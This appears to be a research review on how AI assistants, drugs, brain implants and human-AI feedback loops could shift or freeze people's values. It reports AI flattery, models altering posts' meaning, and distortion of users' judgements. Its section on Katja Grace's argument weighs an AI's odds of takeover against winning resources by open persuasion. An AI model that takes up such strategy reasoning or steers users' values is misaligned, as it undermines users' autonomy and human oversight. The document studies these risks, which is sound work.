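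Those are large effects, but people faced the same dilemmas at every stage, so they may have remembered the conclusions they had reached with the chatbot. A second experiment found that the influence carried over to their opinions on public policies, which memory can't explain as easily. A person could also become more utilitarian by changing only how she weighs people against one another, while still caring about all the same people.

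Some of the changes of mind in studies like these could be ordinary inconsistency. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of people reversed their judgement on one classic dilemma after reading an AI's counterargument, and 37% did so on another. But the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues showed that people reverse some of their answers even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

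The experiment that came closest to measuring values themselves is *Deflecting the Value Compass*, which used a questionnaire based on Schwartz's value types. Its 200 American participants advised strangers on real dilemmas, and most of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The shift towards personal concerns mentioned earlier was mainly towards power and achievement, and participants' ratings of concern for others hardly fell. By the next task, which they did without AI, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared.

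The conversation probably changed which of their values they had in mind rather than how much they cared about each one. This could still matter, because people base decisions on what is on their mind, and some decisions are hard to undo. If Miriam talked to an assistant just before deciding whether to move away from her family, a shift lasting half an hour could affect the next ten years of her life.

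Longer-lasting effects on answers to value questionnaires seem possible. According to the same paper, an earlier 30-minute intervention without a chatbot still had detectable effects after four weeks. But no experiment has yet shown that talking with AI changes, even for a few months, what people care about for its own sake.

### Companionship

Miriam didn't have to lose an argument to end up ignoring her children's calls. She may simply have had better company.

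Kirk and colleagues tested this possibility in a four-week trial with the 2,028 adults they had surveyed. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it act friendlier and seek a relationship with some users, and act colder with others. People talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. The friendly versions were initially 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Even so, people who talked to them felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in AI companionship in future (by about 6 points on each measure). They were neither happier nor less lonely than people with the cold versions. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

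Wanting an AI's company for its own sake would be a new value, and this is perhaps the clearest experimental sign of one forming. The people in the trial may only have picked up a habit, though. The researchers also found that the friendly versions made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, and that a single conversation had no such effect a month later. Repeated contact may therefore have effects that one-off experiments can't detect.

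Other trials have found smaller effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with an AI companion to three weeks of daily word games and found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), notes that the word games were more habit-forming than the chats.

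The effects may depend on how the AI behaves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one in which people talked to flattering, neutral or challenging AIs every other day for three weeks. The finding in its title would help explain Miriam's case. She could love her children as much as before but find their calls more tiring and answer fewer of them.

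The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users and to confide in the chatbots more. People who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person and had slightly lower well-being. But the researchers measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbots displaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. They also didn't measure users' values.

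These studies do suggest how AI could make a change last. An assistant that Miriam talks to every day could reinforce a new opinion, much as friends at church do in Kiley and Vaisey's example, especially if she sees less of the people who would have disagreed with it. That would remove one of the main reasons to expect the effects of persuasion to fade. No study has followed people's values through years of daily use, so whether this happens is unknown.

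### What happens in real conversations

Experiments show what AI can do to people, but not how often it happens. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when the paper came out. Among other things, the team looked for users handing their moral judgements over to the AI, for example by asking who is right in a quarrel and accepting the answer without question. In severe cases, users did this systematically and made remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

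Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. If there were 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, 10,000 to 100,000 of them would be severe. Problems were more common on topics where values matter most. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

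The researchers found potential for distortion, but no case in which a user's value judgements had actually been distorted. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they could count a case only if the user recognised it in the same conversation. They did find people who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me". Someone whose values had really changed would probably have no complaint, just as Miriam is content and would tell any assistant so.

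### Winning people over instead of taking over

So far, chatbots have influenced people either by accident or because someone instructed them to. Katja Grace has pointed out that an AI with unusual values of its own might also try to spread them, and that open persuasion could work better than seizing power.

Many researchers worry about an AI that hides its aims until it is strong enough to take over the world. Grace argues that this would usually be a bad strategy for an AI that is more capable than most people but not capable enough to be sure of winning. Suppose it has a one in 1,000 chance of taking over, but could instead use articles, videos and conversations to get 1% of the world's resources used as it would like. If it values outcomes in proportion to the share of resources it gets, persuasion is worth ten times as much. These numbers are invented, but on the same assumption, persuasion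 is the better option whenever the share it could win that way is larger than its chance of taking over.

One objection is that a small share might not last, because whoever eventually gains control could undo it. Grace replies that if someone is going to end up with everything, an AI that already has some influence has a chance of being the one. If Grace is right, we should expect fewer AIs to scheme in secret and more to campaign in public, where they would be easier to notice. But human values could then change a great deal before any AI was able to take over by force. Grace also notes that this need not be bad. An AI that wanted red stripes next to the letter X might persuade people to adopt a striped logo, which would do little harm, but people would lose much more if an AI wanted them to spend their whole lives painting stripes and persuaded them to do it.

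The experiments partly support Grace's argument. In the study by Velez and colleagues, open persuasion worked about ten times as well as hidden persuasion. But people have to be willing to listen, and most of the effect fades. An AI that won people over would have to keep doing so, probably in competition with other AIs and people who wanted something else. If the AI only needs to change what people buy or display, that looks feasible, but there is much less evidence that it could change what they care about most.

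### How far should an assistant nudge?

Even ordinary assistants seem to have some influence on people's judgements, so the companies that build them have to decide what kind of influence is acceptable. One option is for the assistant to do what users ask and keep moral views out of it. Many people would find this the least intrusive, but neutrality is hard to achieve, because even an assistant that only lists considerations has to put one first. The chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* had instructions not to recommend a decision or advocate any value, but people's priorities still shifted, in much the same direction with all three companies' models.

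Another option is to help people work out what they value. Sharma and colleagues favour this because they think each person must discover their own values. In their view, an AI that substitutes its moral judgement for the user's risks disempowering the user, even if the aim is to help. If Miriam asked whether to skip church, a good assistant would ask what she gets from going. This avoids the worst cases, but the choice of questions can also steer her. She might decide differently if the assistant asked how tired she is on Sundays than if it asked who would miss her.

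A third possibility is for the assistant to encourage good character. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, William MacAskill took a position between a fully obedient AI and one that pursues its own goals. He noted that assistants already refuse some requests, and he would go further by giving them broad "prosocial drives", so that they might, for example, prompt users to think about how a decision affects other people. But he thought they shouldn't promote a particular moral view. He would accept a nudge if the user would, on reflection, consider it better for her, or if it clearly benefited society and didn't matter much to her.

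Wiblin objected that the idea gives many people "the creeps", and that even those who like Claude's values might not want an assistant shaped by people with very different ones. MacAskill's answer is to keep to aims that hardly anyone would dispute. That works for only some of Miriam's choices. Few people would mind an assistant reminding her to call her children. Encouraging her to go back to church might do as much for her ties to other people, and would be right judged by her values at forty, but many designers would see it as taking sides on religion. An assistant that supported her family life but kept quiet about her faith would favour one of her values over another. Whether either kind of influence is legitimate depends on which changes she would endorse and when she would endorse them.

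Developers' published guidelines mostly combine neutrality with support for the user's own thinking. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic also wants Claude to have a good character of its own, which brings the company closer to MacAskill's position.

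Commercial incentives may work against guidelines that forbid an AI assistant to take over its users' judgements. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. Kirk and colleagues found that people found a friendly AI less engaging after a month than their first reactions suggested. Companies have often trained their models on ratings of single conversations. A company that relied heavily on such ratings could end up with an assistant that takes over its users' judgements despite the guidelines.

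## Could drugs, brain devices or edited minds change values directly?

A drug or an electrode acts directly on the brain, so it can change what Miriam wants without giving her a reason to want it, whereas an assistant can influence her only through what it tells or asks her. Doctors have seen this happen many times, mostly by accident. The clearest cases involve appetites, and there is much less evidence about values.

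### Dopamine drugs and gambling

People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and learn from rewards. Many take dopamine agonists, which activate the brain's dopamine receptors. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (2019), a review for psychiatrists, describes "Ms. A", a conscientious woman in her fifties with no history of serious gambling. A few months after she started the agonist pramipexole, her occasional trips to the casino became longer and more expensive. Over the next two years, her neurologist raised the dose, and she gambled away $1 million, some of it from the family business.

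Ms. A knew that she was doing harm and couldn't stop. She also felt driven to eat junk food, although she no longer enjoyed even her favourite dishes. Both urges disappeared within two weeks of her giving up the drug. Similar behaviour returned when she briefly tried another agonist, which strongly suggests that the drugs were the cause.

The review also reports a survey of 3,090 patients on medication in the United States and Canada, which covered compulsive gambling, sexual behavior, buying and binge eating. It found compulsive gambling in 5.0% of patients and compulsive sexual behavior in 3.5%. Among patients taking an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of the four compulsions, compared with 6.9% of the others. A survey at one date misses compulsions that start later, so Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders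 in Parkinson's disease*. They estimated that, among patients with no compulsion at the start, 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop one within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never had.

These patients were not randomly assigned to their drugs, and younger people are more likely both to receive agonists and to develop compulsions. But the risk rose with dose and length of treatment, and two studies found untreated patients no more prone to compulsions than healthy people. The drugs very probably cause most of the difference.

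Stopping the drug usually helps, though often more slowly than it did for Ms. A. Corvol's team followed 30 people with compulsions who stopped taking their agonist, and half were free of the problem after a year, according to Neuroscience News' *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018). *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports that 53.8% of its 78 patients with compulsions still had them about four years later, but doctors had decided to withdraw the agonist in only 19.2% of those cases, so the figure mostly describes people who kept taking it. Stopping can also bring anxiety, depression and drug cravings. Ms. A's movement got worse, and her family's business had already closed.

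An appetite changed in Ms. A, but she still cared about her family and its business, which is why she hated what she was doing. Other cases may be less clear. Laura Boylan, a neurologist who wrote an editorial on the Corvol study, pointed out that some patients may not consider their compulsions a problem. A man who gambles every day and defends it might have acquired a new value, or he might be making excuses for a compulsion. The studies counted both kinds of patient the same way.

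### Deep brain stimulation

When drugs don't control Parkinson's disease well enough, surgeons can implant electrodes that send pulses of current into a small region deep in the brain. Circuits that control movement in this region run close to circuits involved in emotion and self-control, so the current could affect both.

How often deep brain stimulation changes people's characters is disputed. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* and found very little evidence that broad traits such as extraversion change. But most studies were small, only one was a randomised trial, and hardly any looked at goals or values. Sceptics of the danger have pointed out that about 150,000 people have implants, and that published reports describe changes in personality or identity in only some of 168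 patients. Critics reply that nobody asked the other patients about such changes. They are right that the small number of reported cases is weak evidence that changes are rare, but they have no reliable estimate of how common the changes are.

Some individual studies do report changes. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, 40 patients took personality tests before surgery and again after three months of stimulation. They scored lower on persistence and somewhat higher on one measure of self-centredness, and their relatives thought they had become worse at thinking ahead. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 patients to look back over a median of four years with stimulation, and 12 said they had become less outgoing. That study had no comparison group, and the disease itself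 gets worse over four years. Doctors also usually reduce dopamine drugs after surgery, which can leave people apathetic.

*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* provides the best evidence on whether patients approve. Its 49 patients identified the personal characteristics they most feared losing. On average, they and their caregivers rated those characteristics as stronger after the operation. This result is reassuring because the study measured change by the patients' own standards rather than with a general personality test.

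But an average can hide bad outcomes for some patients. In interviews for *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and family members described changes such as becoming irritable or selfish. Some of these changes disappeared within months, while others remained. Patients may also misjudge how they have changed. Scharfenort and colleagues found that people with stimulators tended to think they had become more agreeable, while their relatives tended to think they had become less agreeable.

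### Psychedelics

Many people say that psychedelic drugs have permanently changed their outlook. Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, tested this by questioning people before and after a ceremony where they took a psychedelic. Among the 122 people whose answers they could compare over six months, beliefs moved away from the view that everything is physical by 0.46 standard deviations. More participants came to believe, for example, that there is a reality beyond the physical world or that all things have some kind of mind. The shift was 0.73 standard deviations among people taking a psychedelic for the first time.

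A survey of people who chose to attend a ceremony can't separate the drug's effects from those of the company or the setting. Timmermann and colleagues therefore added the same questions to a depression trial, in which 30 patients had therapy with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and 29 took an ordinary antidepressant. Only the psilocybin group's beliefs shifted noticeably, but the evidence for a difference between the groups was weak. The researchers put the chance of so large a difference arising by luck at about 4%, counting only differences in the direction they expected. The usual test counts both directions and would give about 8%, which misses the conventional 5% threshold. Other researchers followed 657 people who took psilocybin outside the laboratory and found little or no change in beliefs of this kind, although people attributed more of a mind to things like plants and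 rocks afterwards.

Psychedelics may change some people's beliefs for months, but this evidence doesn't show that they change values. A new belief can change how someone acts on the values they already have. If Miriam stopped praying because she concluded that nobody was listening, a drug that convinced her of a spiritual reality might lead her to pray again without making her care more about God.

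In the ceremonies, beliefs shifted more among people who felt emotionally in step with the group, especially those who tended to conform. Earlier work suggests that psychedelics make people more suggestible while the effects last. The drug may therefore work partly by making people easier to persuade, and what they come to believe could depend on who is with them. People whose beliefs shifted more also tended to have larger improvements in well-being, which suggests that many were happy with the result. But a convinced materialist might have objected beforehand that feeling better is not evidence that the new beliefs are true.

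### Appetite drugs

Semaglutide and similar drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone that reduces hunger. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity, but some patients also unexpectedly lost interest in alcohol, according to the editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*.

Trials have partly confirmed these stories. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* describes the first trial, which tested weekly injections of exenatide, an older drug of this type, in 127 people who had sought treatment for heavy drinking. Only 58 people finished, and the drug didn't reduce heavy drinking overall, though it seemed to help participants with obesity. Semaglutide has done better. *GLP-1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that low doses reduced people's weekly cravings, how much they drank on drinking days, and how much they chose to drink in a laboratory.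 Results still vary by measure, and researchers don't know whether the drug makes alcohol less rewarding or makes people feel ill.

Like pramipexole, these drugs seem to change an appetite, but patients are likely to judge the change very differently. Pramipexole gave Ms. A a desire that conflicted with her values. Semaglutide can weaken such a desire in people who seek treatment for drinking, since they have usually decided already that they would rather want alcohol less. Someone who took it only to lose weight, and had always enjoyed a glass of wine with friends, might welcome the change less.

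A change in appetite could still change values later. If Miriam used to drink with friends from church and stopped enjoying it, she might see less of the people who kept her going to church. None of the trials lasted long enough, or measured the right things, to detect this.

### What stronger technology could add

Drugs designed to strengthen or weaken a particular motive, such as ambition or loyalty to a spouse, are still hypothetical. Every effect on motives described so far began as a side effect of a treatment for something else. The closest drugs in trials are GLP-1 drugs for alcohol problems, which target a craving. Strong AI might find promising molecules much faster, but testing them could remain slow because it can take years to tell a lasting change in someone's values from ordinary variation.

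Brain implants are at a similar stage. Doctors regularly use stimulators to treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers are testing implants that let paralysed people control a computer by thinking about moving. The implants being tested interpret signals about movement, and no device can find a person's concern for their children in the brain, let alone adjust it.

Genetic choice would work on the next generation instead. Parents who use IVF can already pay companies to compare embryos' genetic scores, mainly for the risk of disease. Choosing among embryos for personality would have only a small effect with scores that predict personality poorly. Suppose a score explains 2% of the differences between people in some trait, such as agreeableness, and the parents choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. On average, the best of ten random draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and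 brothers and sisters differ in their scores with only half the variance of the whole population. The expected gain is therefore

$$1.54 \times \sqrt{0.02 \times 0.5} \approx 0.15 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

If better science raised the 2% to 20%, the gain would be about 0.49. Both figures are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that all ten embryos are healthy and that the score works as well within families as between them. Editing many genes at once could in theory do much more, but nobody can do that safely in an embryo. Even if that changed, the children would need about eighteen years to grow up, so genetic choice could matter a good deal in a slow transition to strong AI but hardly at all in a fast one.

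Digital minds would bring the largest change. Developers can already alter an AI model's behaviour by changing its parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. They can also adjust its internal activity while it runs, as Kirk and colleagues did to make a chatbot friendlier. A digital mind with human memories and values, perhaps copied from someone's brain, does not exist, and nobody knows how to make one. If one existed, whoever controlled the computer could copy the mind, edit the copy, watch how it behaved and try again. Trials that take years with human patients might take days. Keeping an unaltered copy would also make any edit easy to undo, if someone with access to that copy still wanted to.

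### Reasons for doubt

Human values may be spread across many habits and feelings, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, which is one reason to doubt that anybody will edit them precisely. Miriam's love for her children presumably involves her memories of them, the way she reacts to their voices and her idea of what a good mother does. A drug that weakened one of these might leave the others intact. Scharfenort and colleagues note that even reported links between brain structure and broad personality traits have often been weak and hard to reproduce.

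This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will soon be able to design people's values, but a weaker reason to doubt that values could change a lot. Pramipexole is a very imprecise way to change values, since doctors prescribe it to help people move, yet it took over Ms. A's life for two years. Producing a particular result takes precision, but values can drift if a widely used product simply pushes many people's motives the same way. A treatment can also change motives before anyone understands how it works. Patients on GLP-1 drugs noticed that they were drinking less before anybody had explained why.

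Precise edits could also have side effects that deter people from using them. Some Parkinson's patients whose compulsions improved when they stopped their agonists became more apathetic, and the review that includes Ms. A's case places apathy and compulsion at opposite ends of one scale. If the brain uses the same system for many kinds of motivation, turning down one desire may turn down others that the person wants to keep. Better tools might solve this for some desires, but others may be impossible to change alone. A person who stopped minding failure, for instance, would probably also lose some of her reasons to try.

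People might also refuse such changes. Most parents would turn down a pill that made them indifferent to their children, but few products would be sold that way. Miriam might well accept a pill that stopped her from lying awake worrying about her son, even though some of that worry may be part of caring about him. People considering deep brain stimulation often fear unwanted changes in themselves, according to the review *Deep Brain Stimulation*, but many go ahead because they want to move normally again. Embryos can't refuse, and a digital mind might not be given a choice.

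Refusal will probably work best against sudden changes that people can see coming. It would work less well against a series of small changes, each of which seems reasonable to someone already changed by the previous one. Some people might use the technology to prevent any further change in themselves, which would create other dangers.

### Laws to protect the mind

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires lawmakers to specially protect brain activity and information taken from it. Two years later, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain signals, to delete the data it held on a former senator. That case concerned brain data, but the amendment's wording on mental integrity could also apply to devices that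 change the brain. The amendment leaves the detailed rules to ordinary legislation.

Most American laws on the subject are narrower. Pluribus News (2026) counted five states that had passed them: Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. The states have mainly added neural data to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws already cover, according to Collins's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), a briefing for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such laws. California's law lets people limit a company's use of their neural data to what the company reasonably needs to provide its service (Risk Management Magazine, *State of Mind*, 2026). The law's definition of neural data leaves out anything a company infers from other sources, so it wouldn't include a guess about Miriam's mood based on her chats with an assistant.

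Privacy protections can make manipulation harder, because a company that can't see how a brain responds will find it harder to learn what changes it, but they don't forbid changing it. Colorado's bill mentions devices that can alter the nervous system's responses, but the rights it gives people are privacy rights over their data, according to Constangy's *Colorado amends its Privacy Act by adding protection for neural data*. Sean Pauzauskie, the foundation's medical director, told Route Fifty that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect the data, not to regulate any AI that might use it (*States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices*, 2025).

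A Vermont law comes closer than any of the privacy laws to protecting a person's values. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed in May, recognises a right to protection from "unauthorized neurotechnological alterations in mental functions critical to personality". However, the act doesn't define those words, ban any product or set a penalty. An earlier version would have prohibited devices from bypassing people's conscious decisions without their consent, according to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation. Under the final act, an advisory council is instead due to recommend definitions and further protections by January 2027.

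Even a stricter version would leave out much of what could change people's values. It would probably not apply to drugs, genetic choice or persuasion by a chatbot, and the word "unauthorized" excludes any change a person agrees to. Ms. A agreed to take pramipexole. Before most of the increases in her dose, she had asked her neurologist whether the drug could cause compulsive behaviour, and the neurologist had said no.

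## How could contact with AI shift or freeze the values of a whole society?

Pramipexole changed Ms. A but not her neighbours. AI could affect a whole society, because many people use the same few models, and developers train new models partly on what those people write. A bias too small to matter to Miriam might matter a lot if it affected everyone she knew, or if it grew a little stronger with each new model.

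### People and models learning from each other

Suppose Miriam asks an assistant whether it's all right to ignore her children's calls when she is tired. It tells her that many parents do this and feel better for it. She takes this as an outside opinion and becomes surer of what she already half believed. But the assistant's answer came from the writings of people much like her, some of whom had asked an assistant first. If she gives the answer a thumbs-up, developers may train the next model on her approval, as though she had reached her view without help. The same opinion then counts twice, because she treats the assistant's answer as independent evidence and the developers treat her approval the same way.

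In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of this loop. One AI and *N* − 1 users all try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user makes a private measurement that is right on average but has some random error. The AI combines all the users' current beliefs and broadcasts the result, and the users combine the broadcast with their own measurements.

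Two trust weights determine how much the AI and its users influence one another. $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own, 0.1 means treating the other's confidence as ten times too high, and 0 means ignoring the other's belief.

Now suppose the AI becomes one unit more confident for no good reason. Each user hears the broadcast and becomes $\lambda_2$ units more confident. The AI then learns from all of them, and $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ units come back from each of the *N* − 1 users. If the total is less than one unit, the echo fades and new measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth. If it is more than one, the echo grows exponentially. Evidence from new measurements grows much more slowly, so whatever the group happened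 to believe early on outweighs everything it learns later. The threshold between the two cases is

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1.$$

With 100 users and one AI, the threshold is a mutual trust of 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Any mutual trust above that is enough for the group to settle on a false belief. If both trust terms are 0.12, an echo grows by a factor of 1.44 each round and is 38 times as strong after ten rounds. If both are 0.08, it shrinks to about 1% of its original strength after ten rounds.

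Qiu and colleagues call this condition relatively weak, but it is harder to meet in large groups than that suggests. They acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more of them. An AI that simply averaged its users' opinions would give each one a weight of 1/(*N* − 1). The left side of the equation would then equal $\lambda_2$, and a false belief would take hold only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Some people do, but that threshold is much higher than 0.1.

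"False" here also means only that the group never reaches exactly the right number. The model assumes that users' errors are independent, so the errors of 100 people largely cancel out even in the early rounds. With trust of 0.12 on both sides, the formulas imply that the group's final error would typically be only a few per cent of the error in one person's measurement. The loop would do more harm if everyone started with the same mistake, because it could entrench that mistake before better evidence arrived.

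It's also unclear how well a model of beliefs about a fact applies to values. There is no obvious way to measure how much a parent ought to care about their children. People who believe in moral facts might count a strong intuition or a good argument as a measurement. People who don't could still accept part of the model, since people often take agreement as a sign that a view is reasonable. Even if there are no moral facts, a feedback loop that echoed agreement could make a society's values more uniform and its members more confident in them.

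An obvious remedy is to train AI models not to count the same opinion twice when people repeat what an AI has told them. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested a training method for this on two models in a simulation. The method reduced double counting by 18% with one model and 14% with the other, which would weaken a feedback loop but not necessarily stop it.

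### Looking for the loop

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with different opinions on a question, such as whether population decline would be good for the young. It also played an expert. The 100 consulted the expert in every round and did not know that it took its views from them. On all four questions they tried, the researchers found that the group converged on an extreme position, near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One question was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. The group began in two camps with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9.

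Real people may not behave like these simulated groups. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions before and after reading Reddit comments, then had six language models play each person. The models changed their opinions more often than the people did, though usually by less, and couldn't reproduce people's starting opinions at all. A group whose members nearly always shift their opinions slightly will converge more easily than one whose members mostly keep theirs. But the models also tended to drift towards neutral answers, so their readiness to change can't explain why the simulated groups ended up at the extremes.

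The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned in nearly 840,000 conversations and selected the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. They scored how varied these concepts were on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated).

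If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and faster after each update, because the new version has learned from more recent human data. The results were mixed. The variety of value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three updates the researchers could test, but for the last GPT-3.5 update, other measures were unclear and one leaned the opposite way. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. For these users, updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

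Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. They don't know why variety dropped, and they couldn't rule out other changes around the same dates. They suggest that the rise among GPT-3.5 users may reflect people learning to use the model for more things. The model versions in the data date from 2023 and early 2024 and were far less capable than the assistants people use now. What people type into a chatbot is also only a rough guide to what they care about. Someone who finds that it writes good essays on immigration may ask for more of them without caring more about immigration.

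### AI between one person and another

An AI can also shift opinions without learning from its users, if people communicate through it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. The models changed it anyway, for example by shifting posts towards gun control and away from atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in similar directions, so switching to a competitor might not help much.

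The researchers then modelled what happens when other people read the edited posts. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight *s* for stubbornness, and the opinions they see around them. The AI keeps a share *m* of what each writer thinks and replaces the rest with its own position. If everyone is equally stubborn and people influence each other evenly, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the AI's one-off bias multiplied by

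$$\frac{1-s}{s+(1-s)(1-m)}.$$

When *m* is 0.9, this comes to 4.7 if people give their original opinion a weight of 0.1, but only 0.9 if the weight is 0.5. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users letting an AI edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. So a small bias can grow considerably only if people are easily influenced. If Kiley and Vaisey are right that most adults keep returning to a settled baseline, people are probably too stubborn about their values for the largest of these effects to occur. Opinions on new subjects, where people have no baseline yet, would be easier to move.

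A company that runs a platform can also affect the direction of the shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's feature for explaining posts, which uses the AI model Grok, on 78 posts about abortion. More than half of Grok's claims about pro-life posts supported the post's position, compared with 35% of its claims about pro-choice posts. When the researchers removed an instruction telling Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. Companies can withdraw such features as easily as they add them. In 2026, LinkedIn dropped its tool for improving posts.

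### Assistants that hold people to their past

A personal assistant could have the opposite effect and keep its user from changing. If Miriam's assistant had remembered that she loved her church, it might have kept suggesting services and hymns, which could have prevented much of what happened to her. But Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who modelled a society where everyone has an assistant, worry about people who need to change and can't.

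In their model, each user has a set of values *V*. Experience pulls *V* towards *E*, the values that would work best in current conditions, with strength *w*. The assistant pulls *V* towards *M*, its picture of what the user values, with strength *α*. Meanwhile, the assistant updates its picture to match the user at a learning rate *λ*, which is unrelated to the trust terms in the earlier model. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, and writing a dot for the rate of change,

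$$\dot V = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V-M).$$

Suppose conditions change at a steady speed *v*. After a while, the user's values and the assistant's picture also move at speed *v*, each some distance behind. Setting $\dot M = v$ in the second equation gives $V - M = v/\lambda$, which is how far the assistant's picture trails the user. Putting that into the first equation, with $\dot V = v$, gives

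$$v = -\frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} + w(E-V), \quad \text{so} \quad E - V = \frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

This lag is how far the user trails behind conditions. With *w* = 0.05, it is 20*v* if the assistant has no influence (*α* = 0). It doubles to 40*v* at the model's default settings of *α* = *λ* = 0.1, and reaches 220*v* if the learning rate *λ* falls to 0.01. Since *v* is the distance conditions move in one time step, the user is 20, 40 or 220 steps out of date. The model doesn't specify how long a step is, but if it were a week, 220 steps would be more than four years.

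Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a risk of lock-in, but this report doesn't count a lag as lock-in. In all three cases, the user's values end up changing as fast as conditions do, only later. The danger is greater if conditions depend on what people value, for example because voters with outdated values keep outdated laws. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". Without AI influence, the formula gives change at half its underlying speed if institutions respond to people as strongly as people respond to conditions. That falls to a third of the underlying speed at the default settings and a twelfth when the learning rate is 0.01, so change slows but doesn't stop.

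In the model, users keep using assistants that hold them back, because how much they use an assistant depends only on how well its picture of their values matches those values. The mismatch settles at $v/\lambda$ however strong the assistant's influence, so a more influential assistant can leave its users further behind without seeming to match their values any less well. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "trust trap". In one simulation of a sudden change in conditions, people with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential ones stayed badly adapted and kept using them. Flattery would make the trap harder to escape, because it would hide whatever mismatch there was.

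The proposed remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence when conditions change and the user is struggling to keep up, then restores it once the user has caught up. The assistant would also have to learn faster during that time, or its old picture would pull the user back as soon as its influence returned. The approach worked in simulation, although the researchers warn that very rapid updating could make values swing back and forth.

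More fundamentally, an adaptive assistant would need a way to tell which values suit the new conditions. The model assumes that every environment has a best set of values, and that people are worse off the further they are from it. If everyone around Miriam lost interest in religion, her faith could count as a failure to adapt, and the assistant would stop supporting it just when she had nobody else to share it with. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish useful change from harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an anchor to the past could protect people from the harmful kind. Someone who thinks Miriam's old values were better would want a longer lag.

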